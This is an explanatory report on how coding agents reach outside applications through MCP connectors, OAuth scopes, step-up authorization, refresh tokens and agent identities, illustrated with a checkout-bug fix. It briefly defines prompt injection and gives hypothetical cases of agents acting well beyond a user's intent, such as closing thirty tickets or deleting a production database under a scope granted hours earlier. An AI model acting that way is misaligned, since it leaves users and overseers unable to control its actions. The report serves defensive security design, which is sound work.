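# Permissions and data exposure when coding agents use outside applications during a task

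## What it means for a coding agent to use an outside application

A coding agent is a large language model (LLM) in a program that lets it edit code, run commands and call other software over many steps. Examples include OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thinks of agents in general as "LLMs calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

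An outside application is any system beyond the code repository and the local machine that a coding agent reads or changes. Much of what a programmer needs to fix a problem is in these systems rather than in the code. Customers' complaints are in a ticket tracker, crash reports in an error monitor, orders in a database, and discussion of all this in a chat service. Once an agent can reach these systems, someone has to decide what it may do in each one, and the data it retrieves goes to new places.

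A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a ticket by itself. It writes a tool call, which is a structured request to run one named operation. The program around the model carries out the request and returns the result as text or data. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Built-In Tool Surface*, describes every interaction between the command-line version of Codex and its model this way. To use an outside application, the program needs a connector, which is the software that links the agent to that application. Vendors also call it an app, a plugin, an integration or an MCP server.

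A model's context is everything it can read at a given step. OpenAI's glossary for Codex lists files, prior messages, tool output and instructions as examples. Tool output matters most for data exposure. A customer record returned by a database query enters the same context as the developer's instructions, and the model can use it at later steps for purposes unrelated to the query.

The application must verify who authorized each request. The usual proof is an access token, a credential that lets its holder use the application within stated limits and without the user's password. Those limits are set by scopes, which are named permissions such as reading issues or writing files. A user typically grants them on a consent screen, under a standard called OAuth.

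A sandbox is a technical boundary on the files, commands and network addresses an agent can reach. It restricts only what happens on the machine where the agent runs. When a remote server edits a ticket on the tracker vendor's own machines, only the token's scopes and the application's own rules limit the edit.

Prompt injection is text that the agent reads and the model treats as an instruction, although the user did not give it. It can come from any application where strangers can write, such as a support desk.

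### A checkout bug

Some customers of an online shop get an error page when they press the pay button. A developer gives a coding agent the ticket number and asks it to fix the bug. The agent reads the ticket, queries the error monitor for checkout crashes, looks up one failing order in the database, and posts a summary in the team's chat.

These four calls expose different things. The ticket holds a customer's complaint, perhaps with an email address that support staff pasted in. The error monitor returns the failing line of code and details of the request that triggered the failure. The order record has a name, a delivery address and a payment status. Those three calls only read data, but the chat post writes a message that everybody in the channel can see, including people who have no access to the orders database. The developer asked for a fix and mentioned only the ticket, so the model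 chose the other three applications itself.

### The path of one call

Suppose the shop uses Sentry, an error-monitoring service, and the agent reaches it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP is an open standard that lets agents find and call tools offered by other software. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025. When its maintainers released a new version on 28 July 2026, they reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main software kits for building with it (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

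In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a "server" is the connector, wherever it runs. The official overview (Model Context Protocol, 2026) uses Sentry's server as its example of one that runs on the application vendor's own platform. The "host" is the agent's program, which opens a separate connection to each server.

The agent's program first requests a list of tools from the Sentry server. Each entry gives the tool's name, a description of what it does and when to use it, and a formal definition of the inputs it accepts. For example, a tool named `search_errors` might take a project and a time range. According to Panaversity's course on building agents, these entries contain no tokens or keys because the server handles authentication itself. The model can therefore use a credential without ever reading it. The specification also permits a server to shorten the list to fit the scopes on the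 caller's token, so a model working with a read-only token might never see a tool for deleting records. This filtering is optional, and some servers may well list tools that then fail. The program merges the lists from all connected servers into one registry for the model, though with many servers it can load the descriptions gradually.

The model's context now contains the ticket, which mentions failed payments since Tuesday, and a set of tool descriptions. The model picks `search_errors` and fills in the checkout project and the days since Tuesday. No person has selected the tool or typed its arguments, which is why the Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled".

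At this point the call has had no effect outside the program, which can still refuse it. Claude Code checks the call against rules that deny a tool, require asking the user, or allow the tool outright. According to Anthropic's documentation, it applies them in that order, so a deny rule overrides an allow rule. Gemini CLI also checks each request against its security policies, and Google's *Tools reference* states that the user must approve tools that modify files or execute shell commands. The draft of AG-UI, a separate protocol for connecting agents to user interfaces, uses the phrase "the agent proposes, the application disposes" for this division of labour.

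MCP does not enforce this check, so its strength depends on the product. The specification recommends but does not require that a human always be able to deny a call, and that programs show the user the inputs before contacting the server. It also lets each program decide how to interact with the user. A product can therefore support MCP whether it asks the user about every call or none.

If the call passes, the program sends it to the server with the tool's name and arguments. Since the July 2026 version, each request carries its own protocol details and credential, and the server cannot rely on having a record of the previous one. If a job needs several linked calls, the server returns an identifier, which the model includes in the next call. The specification warns server developers that such an identifier is "a name, not a capability", and that they should check the caller's authority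 every time.

The server then validates the inputs and queries the application. It can also pause and return a question for the user. Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, welcomed this feature in the maintainers' release post because it would let Supabase's tools ask for confirmation before running a query that deletes data. Because the question comes from the server, this check does not depend on the agent's own rules.

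Finally, the result comes back as text, structured data or an image, and the program places it in the context. If the call failed, the result has an error marker, and the specification recommends passing the error on to the model so it can correct its arguments and try again. If the call succeeded, the model now has the error message, the failing line and the number of an affected order. It uses the order number to write its next call, which goes to the database.

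MCP's designers limited what each connector can see. According to the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers, and the full history stays with the host. Sentry's server receives the project and the dates, but not the ticket.

That separation holds between servers, but the data they return is combined in the model's context. By the time the agent writes its chat summary, the model can read the complaint, the crash report and the customer's address, and any of these can end up in the text it sends to the chat service, even though no server has accessed another. The transfer is visible only in the arguments of the last call, which is a good reason to take the recommendation about showing inputs seriously.

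### Five routes to the same data

An agent could look up the failing order through a local or remote MCP server, a connector that the agent's vendor hosts, a command-line tool or a browser. With every method, the result enters the context, so the agent's program and whoever runs the model receive it. The methods differ in who holds the credential and who else handles the data.

| Route | Who holds the credential | Who else can see the data |
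|---|---|---|
| Local MCP server | The developer's machine | No other company, unless the server's code forwards data |
| Remote MCP server | The agent's program, as a token for that server | The server's operator |
| Vendor-hosted connector | The agent's vendor | The agent's vendor |
| Command-line tool | The tool's saved login on the developer's machine | No other company, in the ordinary case |
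| Browser session | The browser, as a signed-in session | Whoever runs the browser: the developer, or a vendor that hosts it |

A local server is a process on the developer's own computer. Anthropic recommends this form for tools that need direct access to the system. It involves few parties, but Jaiswal (2026) recalls in *MCP 2026-07-28* that many early servers ran locally with no authorisation. The lack of authorisation is less worrying when a single program on one laptop talks to the server than it would be on a network, but the agent can still ask for anything the process can reach.

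To use a remote server, the developer supplies only a web address and, usually, a sign-in. Claude Code added support for remote servers in June 2025. Anthropic's *Remote MCP support in Claude Code* (2025) presented it as a way to pull context from project-management systems and knowledge bases, and to take actions in them, without maintaining a local server. The developer signs in once in the browser, and madplay's *External Tool Integration and MCP* notes that the resulting access token is then stored on the developer's machine. How much the server's operator learns depends on whether it also runs the application. Sentry already has the shop's crash reports, so running the server shows it little beyond the agent's queries, whereas a third company running a server for someone else's application sees both the queries and the answers.

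A vendor-hosted connector moves the credential to the company that makes the agent. Replit's *Connectors* describes how this works at Replit, whose agent builds applications from written requests. The user signs in to a service once, and the connection then belongs to the user's Replit account and persists across every app the user builds. With the user's permission, the Slack connector can read private channels and direct messages and can send messages as the user. It cannot go beyond what the connected Slack account can access, but that still covers every conversation the developer takes part in, and fixing the checkout bug requires only one channel.

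Command-line tools need no connector. Many services have a program that developers run in a terminal, and a developer who signed in to it months ago has left a working login on the machine. When the agent runs that program, the application receives the developer's usual credential. An advantage of this route is that a command can filter a large source before anything reaches the model. Weekly Digest's *The best tools I give Codex are bespoke CLIs* describes a Codex user who has connectors but also keeps command-line tools for sources too large to load whole into the conversation.

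The disadvantage is that rules for connectors may not cover commands. The University of Vermont's guide to Claude Code notes that the agent can reach files through built-in file tools or shell commands, and that a control on one does not automatically cover the other. The same reasoning applies to a chat service with both a connector and a signed-in command-line tool, so an administrator who wants to limit posting has to set the limit for both. In one of Claude Code's modes, according to Anthropic, commands inside the sandbox run without a permission prompt, while a command that needs a network address outside the permitted list goes back to the ordinary permission check. Whether the developer is asked about a call to the chat service can then depend on a list of network addresses written for another purpose.

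The browser route gives an agent the broadest access. OpenAI offers a Chrome extension for Codex, with its own browser permissions and website approvals. A signed-in browser session generally has no scopes like a token's. The agent gets the same pages and buttons as the signed-in person, so a task that needs one order record may run in a session where the agent can also issue refunds.

### How many tools one session can hold

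The example involved only four calls, but a model may have many more tools to choose from. Willison's *Codex Tool Reference* (2026) lists the 232 tool interfaces available on 31 August 2026 in a "Codex Work session", the page's term for a session of ChatGPT Work, the agent product that OpenAI had announced in July. GitHub accounted for 89 of them, Gmail for 21, Google Calendar for 15 and Google Contacts for 3, together 55 per cent of the total. The category for running code and handling files had 8.

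The session also held 44 skills, which are packages of written instructions for using the tools. One covers using the browser, both on public sites and on sites that need a login. Under this skill, the model should prefer a plugin wherever one applies, should not turn to the browser when a plugin is missing or fails, and should enter sign-in credentials only through a dedicated function. These directions are sensible, but a skill is text in the model's context, so it guides the model's choices without technically enforcing them.

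The inventory describes one person's unusual setup on one day. It includes nine tools for the property site Zillow, eleven in a category named "Pets", and two of Willison's own databases. A developer on a company account would have a different list, and Willison notes that availability changes with permissions, connected apps and installed plugins. The number of interfaces also doesn't measure use, since most tasks would involve only a few of them. Still, the inventory shows that a couple of familiar connections can add over a hundred operations, far more than most people would expect when they connect an account.

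### Three decisions

The inventory lists the tools a program had made available to a model. It does not show what the connected accounts permitted, or which calls would have run without asking Willison first. Granting access to an account, making a tool available and approving an action are separate decisions, often made by different people, and they are easy to confuse.

Access is granted in the outside application or on its consent screen, and this determines what the credential can do. For GitHub, the final decision may belong to the organisation's owners, who choose within GitHub which repositories the app can reach, according to OpenAI's help page on connecting ChatGPT. The developer in the example might connect GitHub and still find that the app can't reach the checkout repository.

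The agent's program controls which tools are available to the agent. According to a copy of the Codex documentation on Mintlify, the settings record separately whether the user has authorised an app and whether the app is enabled in Codex. A user can disable an app that remains authorised. A tool can also be available without the access it needs. In GitHub's system for running agents in automated workflows, the tools for alerts about vulnerable software packages need two further read permissions on the token, which adding the tools does not grant.

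Approving an action is the last step, after the model has written a particular call. Claude Code's manual mode prompts the user before editing files or running most commands, and the user can approve the action once or allow it from then on. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Codex also separates the approval setting for an individual tool from the settings for authorising and enabling the app.

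Teaching slides from UT Austin reduce this to two questions: what can the agent touch, and when must it ask? This works well for files on a laptop, where one person usually controls the whole machine. For outside applications, the first question has to cover both the account's permissions and the agent's list of tools, which are in different systems and may have different owners. The option to allow an action "from then on" further complicates the scheme, because a developer who is asked about one chat message can end up approving later ones too.

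The difference is clearest when the developer wants to remove the agent's access to the team's chat after the fix. Refusing the next request blocks one message but leaves the tool in place. Disabling the tool stops this agent from using it, but the token stays valid for any other program that holds it. Revoking the grant in the chat service invalidates the token. Even then, a command-line tool or a browser in which the developer is still signed in may keep working, because each has its own login.

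## How access is granted and widened during a task

Before the agent in the checkout example can read the ticket, its program needs an access token for the tracker. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a procedure for getting one, built from parts of OAuth and related standards. MCP's maintainers revised the procedure in the version of 28 July 2026. Authorization is optional in MCP, so a server that only searches public documentation doesn't need it. The official specification recommends the procedure for servers that restrict access and communicate over the web.

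In OAuth's terms, the user is the resource owner, and the agent's program is the client, which acts on the user's behalf. The client requests the token and attaches it to every call. The tracker's connector is the resource server, which checks the token before returning anything. An authorization server signs the user in, asks for consent and issues the token. The company that runs the connector may also run the authorization server, or someone else may. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) compares the authorization server to a passport office and the connector to a bouncer, who checks the passport but also applies the venue's own rules.

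### From a refused request to a token

The program begins by asking for the ticket with no token at all. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* sets out what follows:

1. The connector refuses with status code 401, which means that a valid token is missing. The refusal points to a document about the connector and may name the scopes the request needs, such as `issues:read`.
2. The program fetches that document, which lists the authorization servers the connector trusts. It then fetches a second document from the authorization server, with the web addresses for signing in and obtaining tokens.
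3. The program identifies itself to the authorization server, usually by giving a web address where a description of the program is published.
4. The program opens the user's browser at the authorization server. The request includes the scopes it wants, the address of the connector, and a scrambled form of a secret it has just generated.
5. The user signs in and accepts or declines on the consent screen.
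6. The authorization server sends the browser back to the program with a code. If the response also names the server that issued it, the program checks that this is the server it asked.
7. The program exchanges the code and the original secret for an access token, and repeats its request for the ticket with the token attached.

The developer sees only the browser page. Someone who intercepts a code can't use it without the secret, and the program finds where to request permission in the two documents.

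Most of this procedure is older than the July revision. Model Context Protocol's release candidate announcement (2026) lists six changes to authorization, two of which keep a program from mixing up authorization servers. An agent's program may deal with a dozen such servers, which makes it easier to send a code to the wrong one, so the program must now check the issuer's name whenever the response includes it. It also must not use client credentials issued by one server at another. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also deprecates an older way for programs to register themselves, in favour of the published description in step 3. Dissanayaka cautions that such a description identifies a program but does not prove which particular agent is calling. Two more changes, on widening scopes and on refresh tokens, matter most for an agent that works for hours.

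Consent applies to a whole category of operations. If the tracker has no narrower permission than `issues:read`, a developer who wants help with one ticket must let the agent read every ticket that the token's account can open.

### Which scopes the agent asks for first

The client requests the scopes listed in the 401 response. If the response lists none, the client requests every scope listed in the connector's document. If there is no list there either, the client leaves scopes out of its request, and the authorization server determines which to grant.

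Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that a general-purpose client usually lacks the knowledge to choose among one application's permissions. A program that connects to hundreds of services, for example, has no way to determine whether `projects:plan` is harmless in a particular tracker. The client can therefore request every permission the application lists, which leaves the choice to the authorization server and the user.

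The rule works well if the list of advertised scopes is short. Under the specification, the list is meant to contain only what basic use requires, but nothing in the procedure enforces this. Suppose the tracker advertises `issues:read`, `issues:write`, `issues:delete` and `projects:admin`, and its refusal doesn't specify a scope. A developer who wants one ticket read then gets a consent screen with four permissions, including the right to delete tickets. Many consent screens offer only "accept" or "cancel", so in practice the developer must grant all four or not connect. If the refusal had specified `issues:read`, the screen would have listed only that permission.

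The breadth of the first grant therefore depends heavily on whoever configured the connector. The best-practices guide's list of common mistakes includes publishing every possible scope and using catch-all scopes such as `full-access`. According to the guide, a broad token does more damage if it leaks, and revoking it interrupts every task that relies on it. Logs also become less informative, because one catch-all permission hides what each operation was for. Some users abandon consent dialogs that request too much access.

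The authorization server can refuse an excessive request. Sourcegraph's *Fix* describes how versions of OpenAI's Codex up to 0.120.0 asked the code-search service for a scope named `user:all`. Sourcegraph limits programs that register themselves through MCP to a scope named `mcp`, so it rejected the request with an error. The limit worked as intended, but a developer would have seen a broken connection, and the help page presents the error as a problem to fix. A single scope also prevents the user from allowing some of a connector's operations and refusing others.

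Access can be divided more finely. Soormally's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes a server from WunderGraph, which makes software for combining data sources behind one interface. An agent needs one scope to connect, another to list the tools and a third to call any tool. Each tool also has its own requirement, such as `employees:read` to look up staff or `employees:write` to change a record. This works only if the agent can obtain more scopes as it needs them.

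### Asking for more in order to comment

Suppose the tracker's refusal did name `issues:read`, and the developer accepted. The agent has read the ticket and fixed the checkout bug, and it now tries to leave a comment for the support team. Its token is genuine and current but doesn't cover writing, so the connector answers with a different refusal:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
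                  scope="issues:write"
```

The agent's program now starts what the specification calls step-up authorization. It combines the scopes it has already requested with those in the refusal:

{`issues:read`} ∪ {`issues:write`} = {`issues:read`, `issues:write`}

The program opens the browser again to request the larger set of permissions. If the developer agrees, the authorization server issues a new token, and the program retries the comment. The specification allows only a few retries before the program must treat the failure as permanent. A program acting for a user should request the additional permissions, but one acting on its own behalf, with no user to ask, may give up immediately.

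The program has to combine the two sets because requesting only the missing scope can trap it in a loop of consent requests. Soormally found this in a test with an example client from MCP's official TypeScript software kit. The client could read employee records, but when it first tried to change one, it received a refusal naming the write scope. It requested only that scope and lost the right to read. When its next read failed, it requested only the read scope and lost the right to write, and the browser kept opening for consent.

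The specification was partly at fault. At the time, it expected servers to repeat the client's existing scopes in each refusal, although the underlying OAuth standard has them name only the scopes the requested operation needs. Soormally proposed that servers state what the operation needs and clients keep track of the scopes they have accumulated. The July revision divides the work this way.

Product support has lagged. WunderGraph reported in April 2026 that most clients, including Claude Code, did not yet respond to a refusal for insufficient scope by requesting a broader token. A user of the code editor Cursor reported in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* that the program showed the error but offered no way to grant more access within the session. These reports may be out of date for any given product, but WorkOS's *MCP* (2026), published in September, mentions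 bug reports about clients that hold a valid refresh token and never show the user the request for more scope.

Poor support for step-up can make the first grant broader. One of WunderGraph's workarounds is to include every required scope in the initial refusal, so that the client never needs to ask again. The user then sees the broad consent screen that step-up was supposed to avoid, and the agent has write access from the start, even if its task never involves writing.

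Guidance also conflicts on how much access to request at each step. The specification advises servers to list every scope the current operation needs when they first refuse a request, so that posting a single comment does not trigger two consent screens. The best-practices guide recommends adding related scopes that are commonly used together. The internet draft *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows* (Jia and Peng, 14 August 2026) proposes that the agent gather the scopes for a whole workflow and ask for consent once.

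Requesting all permissions at the start suits a workflow whose steps are known beforehand, such as a nightly report, and the user may review one request more carefully than the last of many. It suits debugging poorly, because when the developer asked for a fix, nobody knew that the agent would try to comment on the ticket. An agent that had to request everything in advance would have to guess, and to avoid interrupting the user later, it would ask for more access than it was likely to need.

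### Permissions accumulate

The union rule only adds. If the agent goes on to attach a log file and to move the ticket into the next release, its token for the tracker grows as follows:

| Operation | Scope named in the refusal | Scopes on the new token |
|---|---|---|
| Read the ticket | `issues:read` | `issues:read` |
| Post a comment | `issues:write` | `issues:read`, `issues:write` |
| Attach a log file | `files:write` | `issues:read`, `issues:write`, `files:write` |
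| Move the ticket to a release | `releases:write` | `issues:read`, `issues:write`, `files:write`, `releases:write` |

Each request was reasonable when the agent made it, but the agent can still change the release plan after the one call that needed that right. If the developer asks it to summarise a ticket the next morning and the connection is still in place, it starts with all four scopes. The specification describes no step in which a program gives a scope back when an operation is finished.

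The program adds new scopes to those it previously *requested*, which may be more than the developer granted. If the developer declined `releases:write` on a screen that allows partial consent, a later request for something else may include it again. The best-practices guide advises programs to remember recent refusals but does not require this.

The set of permissions can shrink if the authorization server issues fewer scopes than the program requested, the user revokes the grant in the application, or the token expires and cannot be renewed. When a user removes a remote server from Claude Code, according to Anthropic, the program deletes its stored tokens but does not revoke them at the authorization server. To revoke them, the user has to run a separate logout command before removing the server, and this works only if the authorization server supports revocation.

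If each scope were dropped after use, the next comment would bring back the consent screen, and people who see the same screen all day tend to stop reading it. Keeping scopes reduces interruptions but lets permissions accumulate. That seems acceptable for `issues:write` in a tracker where comments are easy to delete, but much less so for a scope that covers deletion or payments. Dissanayaka points out that with step-up, each widening is a separate event for an auditor to find, whereas a broad first grant produces only one.

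### One token for one server

The tracker's token is valid only at the tracker's connector. The agent's program names the connector in its requests to the authorization server, and the authorization server records that connector in the token as the intended recipient, or audience. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires every connector to check that a token was issued for it and to reject any other. The database connector would therefore have to refuse the tracker's token if the program sent it there by mistake.

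The rule matters because an access token works for whoever holds it. An agent's program may send tokens to a dozen connectors with different operators, and a connector run by a stranger should not be able to use a token it receives to get into the company's database. The protection depends on whether the authorization server supports this binding and whether the connector checks it. Clients have to name the connector even if the authorization server ignores the name.

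A connector must not pass on the agent's token. For example, if a third company runs the connector for the tracker, the connector needs a second token to fetch a ticket through the tracker's API. The tracker's authorization server issues this token to the connector itself. If the connector forwarded the agent's token instead, the tracker might log the request under the wrong identity, and usage limits and monitoring that depend on knowing the caller could fail. If several services accepted the same token, a break-in at one of them would also expose the others.

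The developer may have granted the agent only `issues:read`, while the connector's own token for the tracker allows much more. The agent is then restricted to reading issues only as long as the connector enforces that limit. The next section covers the separate choice of whose account the connector's token belongs to.

### Refresh tokens

The security rules recommend short-lived access tokens, so that a leaked one soon stops working. A debugging task may last longer than the token. With a refresh token, the agent's program can get a new access token from the authorization server without opening the browser or involving the user.

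A client may ask for a refresh token by adding the `offline_access` scope to its request, if the authorization server offers that scope. The authorization server decides whether to issue the token. Connectors should not list `offline_access` among their requirements, because reading a ticket doesn't depend on how long the program stays connected. If the client is a program that cannot keep a permanent secret, such as one installed on a laptop, the authorization server must replace the refresh token as the program uses it, which limits how long a stolen copy stays useful.

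Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, presents the July guidance on refresh tokens as a response to agents that keep working long after the user's first interaction. Tabata notes that this arrangement is familiar from older business software, but that agents may make it more common. An access token that expires after an hour limits the damage from a leak to about an hour, but the agent can work for longer because the program can keep renewing the token. WorkOS describes connections that last for days this way without the user signing in again.

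### Local servers take credentials from the environment

The authorization procedure is designed for connectors that communicate over the web. Many local connectors instead use STDIO, where the agent's program starts the connector itself and exchanges text with it directly. Under the specification, these connectors should not follow the authorization procedure and should instead read their credentials from the environment, a set of named values that a process receives when it starts. In Claude Code, the developer can supply such a value on the command line when adding the connector.

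For the tracker, this value would typically be a key that the developer created earlier on the tracker's settings page. The key's permissions are fixed when it is created. The program gets no 401 response listing the scopes to request, and no consent screen appears when the agent tries to comment. With a read-only key, the comment fails until the developer creates a different key. A key with full access gives the agent that access from its first call.

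A local connector can be stricter or looser than a remote one, depending on the permissions of its key, which the developer may have chosen months ago for another purpose. A read-only key sets a firm limit because the agent cannot start a request to widen it. But developers may be tempted to create a key with broad permissions once and never return to the settings page. Some remote connectors also use a fixed key and bypass the consent screen. Anthropic's instructions cover servers that require such a key in each request.

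### Consent now, action later

OAuth authorization shows that a user agreed to a category of operations at some point, but not that the user wants the specific operation the agent is about to perform. WorkOS gives the example of an agent that calls a tool to delete a production database, using a scope the user granted three hours earlier. The request goes through because the token is valid, is for the right server, and has sufficient scope. Dissanayaka similarly notes that OAuth records consent once, and the agent may then act hundreds of calls later in ways the user never pictured.

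In a milder version of the checkout example, the developer grants `issues:write` at 10 a.m. so that the agent can post a comment. At 4 p.m., the agent closes thirty tickets that look like duplicates. If the same scope covers closing tickets, the authorization procedure does not distinguish the closures from the comment.

WorkOS separates two checks a server might make. The first is whether a program may perform an operation, which scopes determine and which doesn't change from hour to hour. The second is whether a person is still there and has recently proved it, which becomes less certain with every hour since the last sign-in. RFC 9470, an OAuth standard for the second check, lets a server refuse a request because the sign-in behind it is too old or too weak, and state how recent or strong the sign-in must be. MCP's authorization specification does not include RFC 9470, so a connector has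 no standard way to tell the agent's program that deleting something requires a fresh sign-in.

MCP's "step-up authorization" is easy to confuse with the "step-up authentication" defined in RFC 9470, and confusing them could do harm. If a server refuses a request because nobody has signed in since yesterday, a program that responds by asking for broader scopes is seeking more access when there may be nobody supervising it.

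WorkOS sells sign-in services and recommends its own product as part of the remedy, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to the gap. However, the specification's list of adopted standards clearly shows the omission. WorkOS also calls the omission defensible because it kept MCP's authorization layer from becoming a system for verifying identity.

An MCP server can pause a tool call and send the user to a web page outside the agent's program, and it must verify the identity of the person who opens that page. The protocol has no field for how recently that person signed in, so the operator has to make the page check this. WorkOS recommends making each approval valid only once and tying it to the user, a fresh sign-in, and the exact operation with its arguments. An approval to close ticket 4412 would then not let the agent close ticket 4413.

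A recent sign-in shows that someone is at the keyboard, but not that they have read what the agent proposes or would agree to it. An approval prompt is meant to address this by showing the person the operation itself. Either check also stops an agent that is working overnight, which its owner may have started so that they didn't have to be present.

Step-up authorization has the side effect of requiring a person to be present at certain points in a task. When the agent first needs `issues:write`, the browser opens and someone has to accept the request. This happens only once for each scope, and later writes proceed without anyone present. If the program requests every scope at the beginning, nobody has to be there even for the first write, which is another reason to start with few scopes.

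### When the employer decides

Large organisations have a different complaint about the consent screen, which is that individual employees decide what to approve. The Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that hosts standards for agents, calls individual consent "the wrong model" for business software and argues that administrators should manage access centrally. An extension to MCP called Enterprise-Managed Authorization lets them do so. When Model Context Protocol announced that the extension was stable, it gave three reasons for it: employees otherwise have to authorise every server separately, security teams cannot enforce a common policy, and people can connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake.

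Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* extension lets the employer's identity provider, the system through which staff sign in to email and other work software, decide whether to grant access. The developer signs in to the agent's program with a company account. When the program needs the tracker, it sends proof of that sign-in to the identity provider and requests a grant. The identity provider checks the employer's policy, which may depend on the developer's team or role. If the policy permits access, the program receives the grant and exchanges it at the tracker's authorization server for an ordinary access token, without the developer seeing a consent screen for the tracker.

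Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension, and Anthropic built it into its products, including Claude Code. The first servers to support it came from companies such as Asana, Figma, Linear and Supabase. Atlassian, which makes the ticket tracker Jira, is testing it in a private beta and still issues its own scoped tokens after checking the employer's grant. The extension is never active by default. The Model Context Protocol interest group for the extension notes that it is useful only when the identity provider, the agent's program and the connector's authorization server all work together.

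There is a strong case for central control when the data belongs to the company. The tickets and orders in the checkout example are the shop's records, and there seems little reason for each developer to decide separately which software may read them. When someone leaves, an administrator can withdraw access in one place. According to the documentation, this takes effect immediately for all clients, but a token the tracker has already issued may keep working until the tracker's connector checks with the identity provider again or the token expires.

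Employees lose some control over their data when the employer grants access for them. The same documentation calls the user-driven model "ideal" for consumer applications because it gives individuals control over what accesses their data. Work accounts also contain personal material, such as direct messages or a calendar with medical appointments. Without a consent screen, employees aren't shown that an agent can read this material or asked whether they agree. The connection may exist from the first sign-in, before any task needs it. In Claude Code, employees can still switch off a server that the organisation provides, but only if they know it is there, and the employer's grant stays in place.

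Central management also leaves a gap between consent and action, and may widen it. An administrator who lets developers write to the tracker decides this weeks before the agent closes thirty tickets, without having seen the task. Under the extension, programs are also not supposed to send users to the tracker's own consent page. When the agent gets a 403 refusal, the employer's policy therefore presumably determines the outcome, and the developer no longer gets even the single interruption that step-up authorization would have caused.

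## Whose account the agent uses and where its credentials are kept

Every access token belongs to an account. When the agent in the checkout example comments on a ticket, the tracker may record the comment under the developer's account, an account shared by several programs, or the agent's own account. The choice of account affects what the agent can open, who appears to have made its changes, and what happens to its access when an employee leaves.

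### Three identities for an agent

A consent screen usually connects the agent to the developer's own account. The agent can then reach no more than that account can, which is true of Replit's Slack connector and, according to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, of GitHub. Nobody has to set up new permissions, and the agent loses access when the developer does. If a developer leaves and loses access to a repository, GitHub deactivates the developer's personal tokens for it. The drawback is that a senior developer may have built up access to a hundred repositories, and the agent gets all of it unless the scopes are narrower.

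Attribution is less reliable when an agent uses a person's credential, because some applications' logs don't distinguish the agent's actions from that person's. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) argues that no later log can distinguish them, but some applications do record the difference. With GitHub's older type of integration, the OAuth app, the records name only the user. With the newer type, the GitHub App, a comment made for a user shows the user's picture with the app's badge on it. GitHub's audit log names the user as the actor but marks the request as coming through an app's token.

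A shared service account belongs to software rather than to a person, and several programs may use it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes company developers creating long-lived credentials for these accounts, embedding them in configuration and attaching standing permissions that nobody reviews. The application's records show only the account's name, so if three developers' agents and a nightly job all use the same account on an issue tracker, the records don't show which of them closed thirty tickets. The account keeps working when an employee leaves, so the nightly job is not interrupted, but any copy of the key the employee kept also works until somebody replaces the key.

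Until August 2026, developers could connect an outside coding tool to Atlas, MongoDB's hosted database service, only by sharing long-lived service account credentials. According to MongoDB's *Introducing Atlas App Connections* (2026), the tool now receives a short-lived token tied to the user's permissions, and Atlas records each action under both the application and the person. If the user revokes access, the tool loses it within 15 minutes. Administrators can choose only between read-only and full access for AI tools, so the change improves attribution more than it limits what an agent may do.

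The remaining option is to give the agent its own identity. A GitHub App can act as itself, with its own permissions and a bot name such as `@jenkins-bot`. The bot has no password, and the app stays installed if the person who installed it leaves the organisation. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes a platform that creates a new identity each time an agent starts and deletes it when the agent stops. Each running agent serves one user and one task, so its identity lasts little longer than the task.

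An agent with its own identity can give people access they don't have themselves. Suppose the shop's bot can read the payments repository and a contractor can't. If the contractor asks the bot to summarise the payments code, GitHub sees a request from the bot, which has permission. The program that runs the bot would have to check who was asking. When a GitHub App acts for a user instead, GitHub does this check by granting only the overlap:

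agent's access = user's access ∩ app's permissions ∩ resources where the app is installed

Some researchers want to combine both identities in one credential. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes giving an agent its own short-lived identity and a token that names the person it acts for, the task, the permitted tools, a budget and an expiry time. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a similar design that binds an agent's credential to its human or organisational owner. No common format exists yet, and *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that platforms issue, delegate and revoke credentials in incompatible ways.

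Someone also has to retire agents' separate identities. Company directories have routines for people who join, change jobs and leave, but *Five Primitives* points out that agents have no such cycle. If the person who installed a bot leaves the company, the bot needs a new owner. Shared agents complicate this because several people may have authorised the same one. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called VERA in which a shared agent keeps its access after one person's authorisation is revoked, as long as another independent chain of authorisation remains valid.

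Separate identities for agents seem uncommon so far. Scalekit's *How to Implement Least Privilege for AI Agent Tool Calls* cites a 2026 survey of 919 practitioners by the software company Gravitee, in which 21.9 per cent treated agents as independent entities with their own scoped credentials. Scalekit sells credential management for agents, and the survey covered agents in general, so the figure is only a rough guide to coding agents.

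### What GitHub lets a developer separate

Whichever identity the agent uses, it can have only the permissions that the application offers. GitHub has several permission systems, and they differ a great deal.

To fix the checkout bug, the agent needs to read and change code in one repository and perhaps comment on an issue there. An OAuth app that works with private code has to request the `repo` scope, which grants read and write access to code in every public and private repository the user can access. The scope also covers commit statuses, collaborators, invitations, webhooks (automatic notifications to other systems) and some organisation resources, including projects and team memberships. GitHub confirms that OAuth apps cannot get read-only access to private code, so an app that only needs to read a repository must also be allowed to edit its contents and settings. Even reading issues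 in a private repository requires `repo`.

Users create personal access tokens, either classic or fine-grained, on a settings page. Classic tokens use the same broad scopes. A fine-grained token belongs to one user or organisation, and its creator can restrict it to particular repositories and set separate permissions for code, issues and other resources. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* says that an organisation's owners can require approval for each fine-grained token, which can read only public resources until they approve it.

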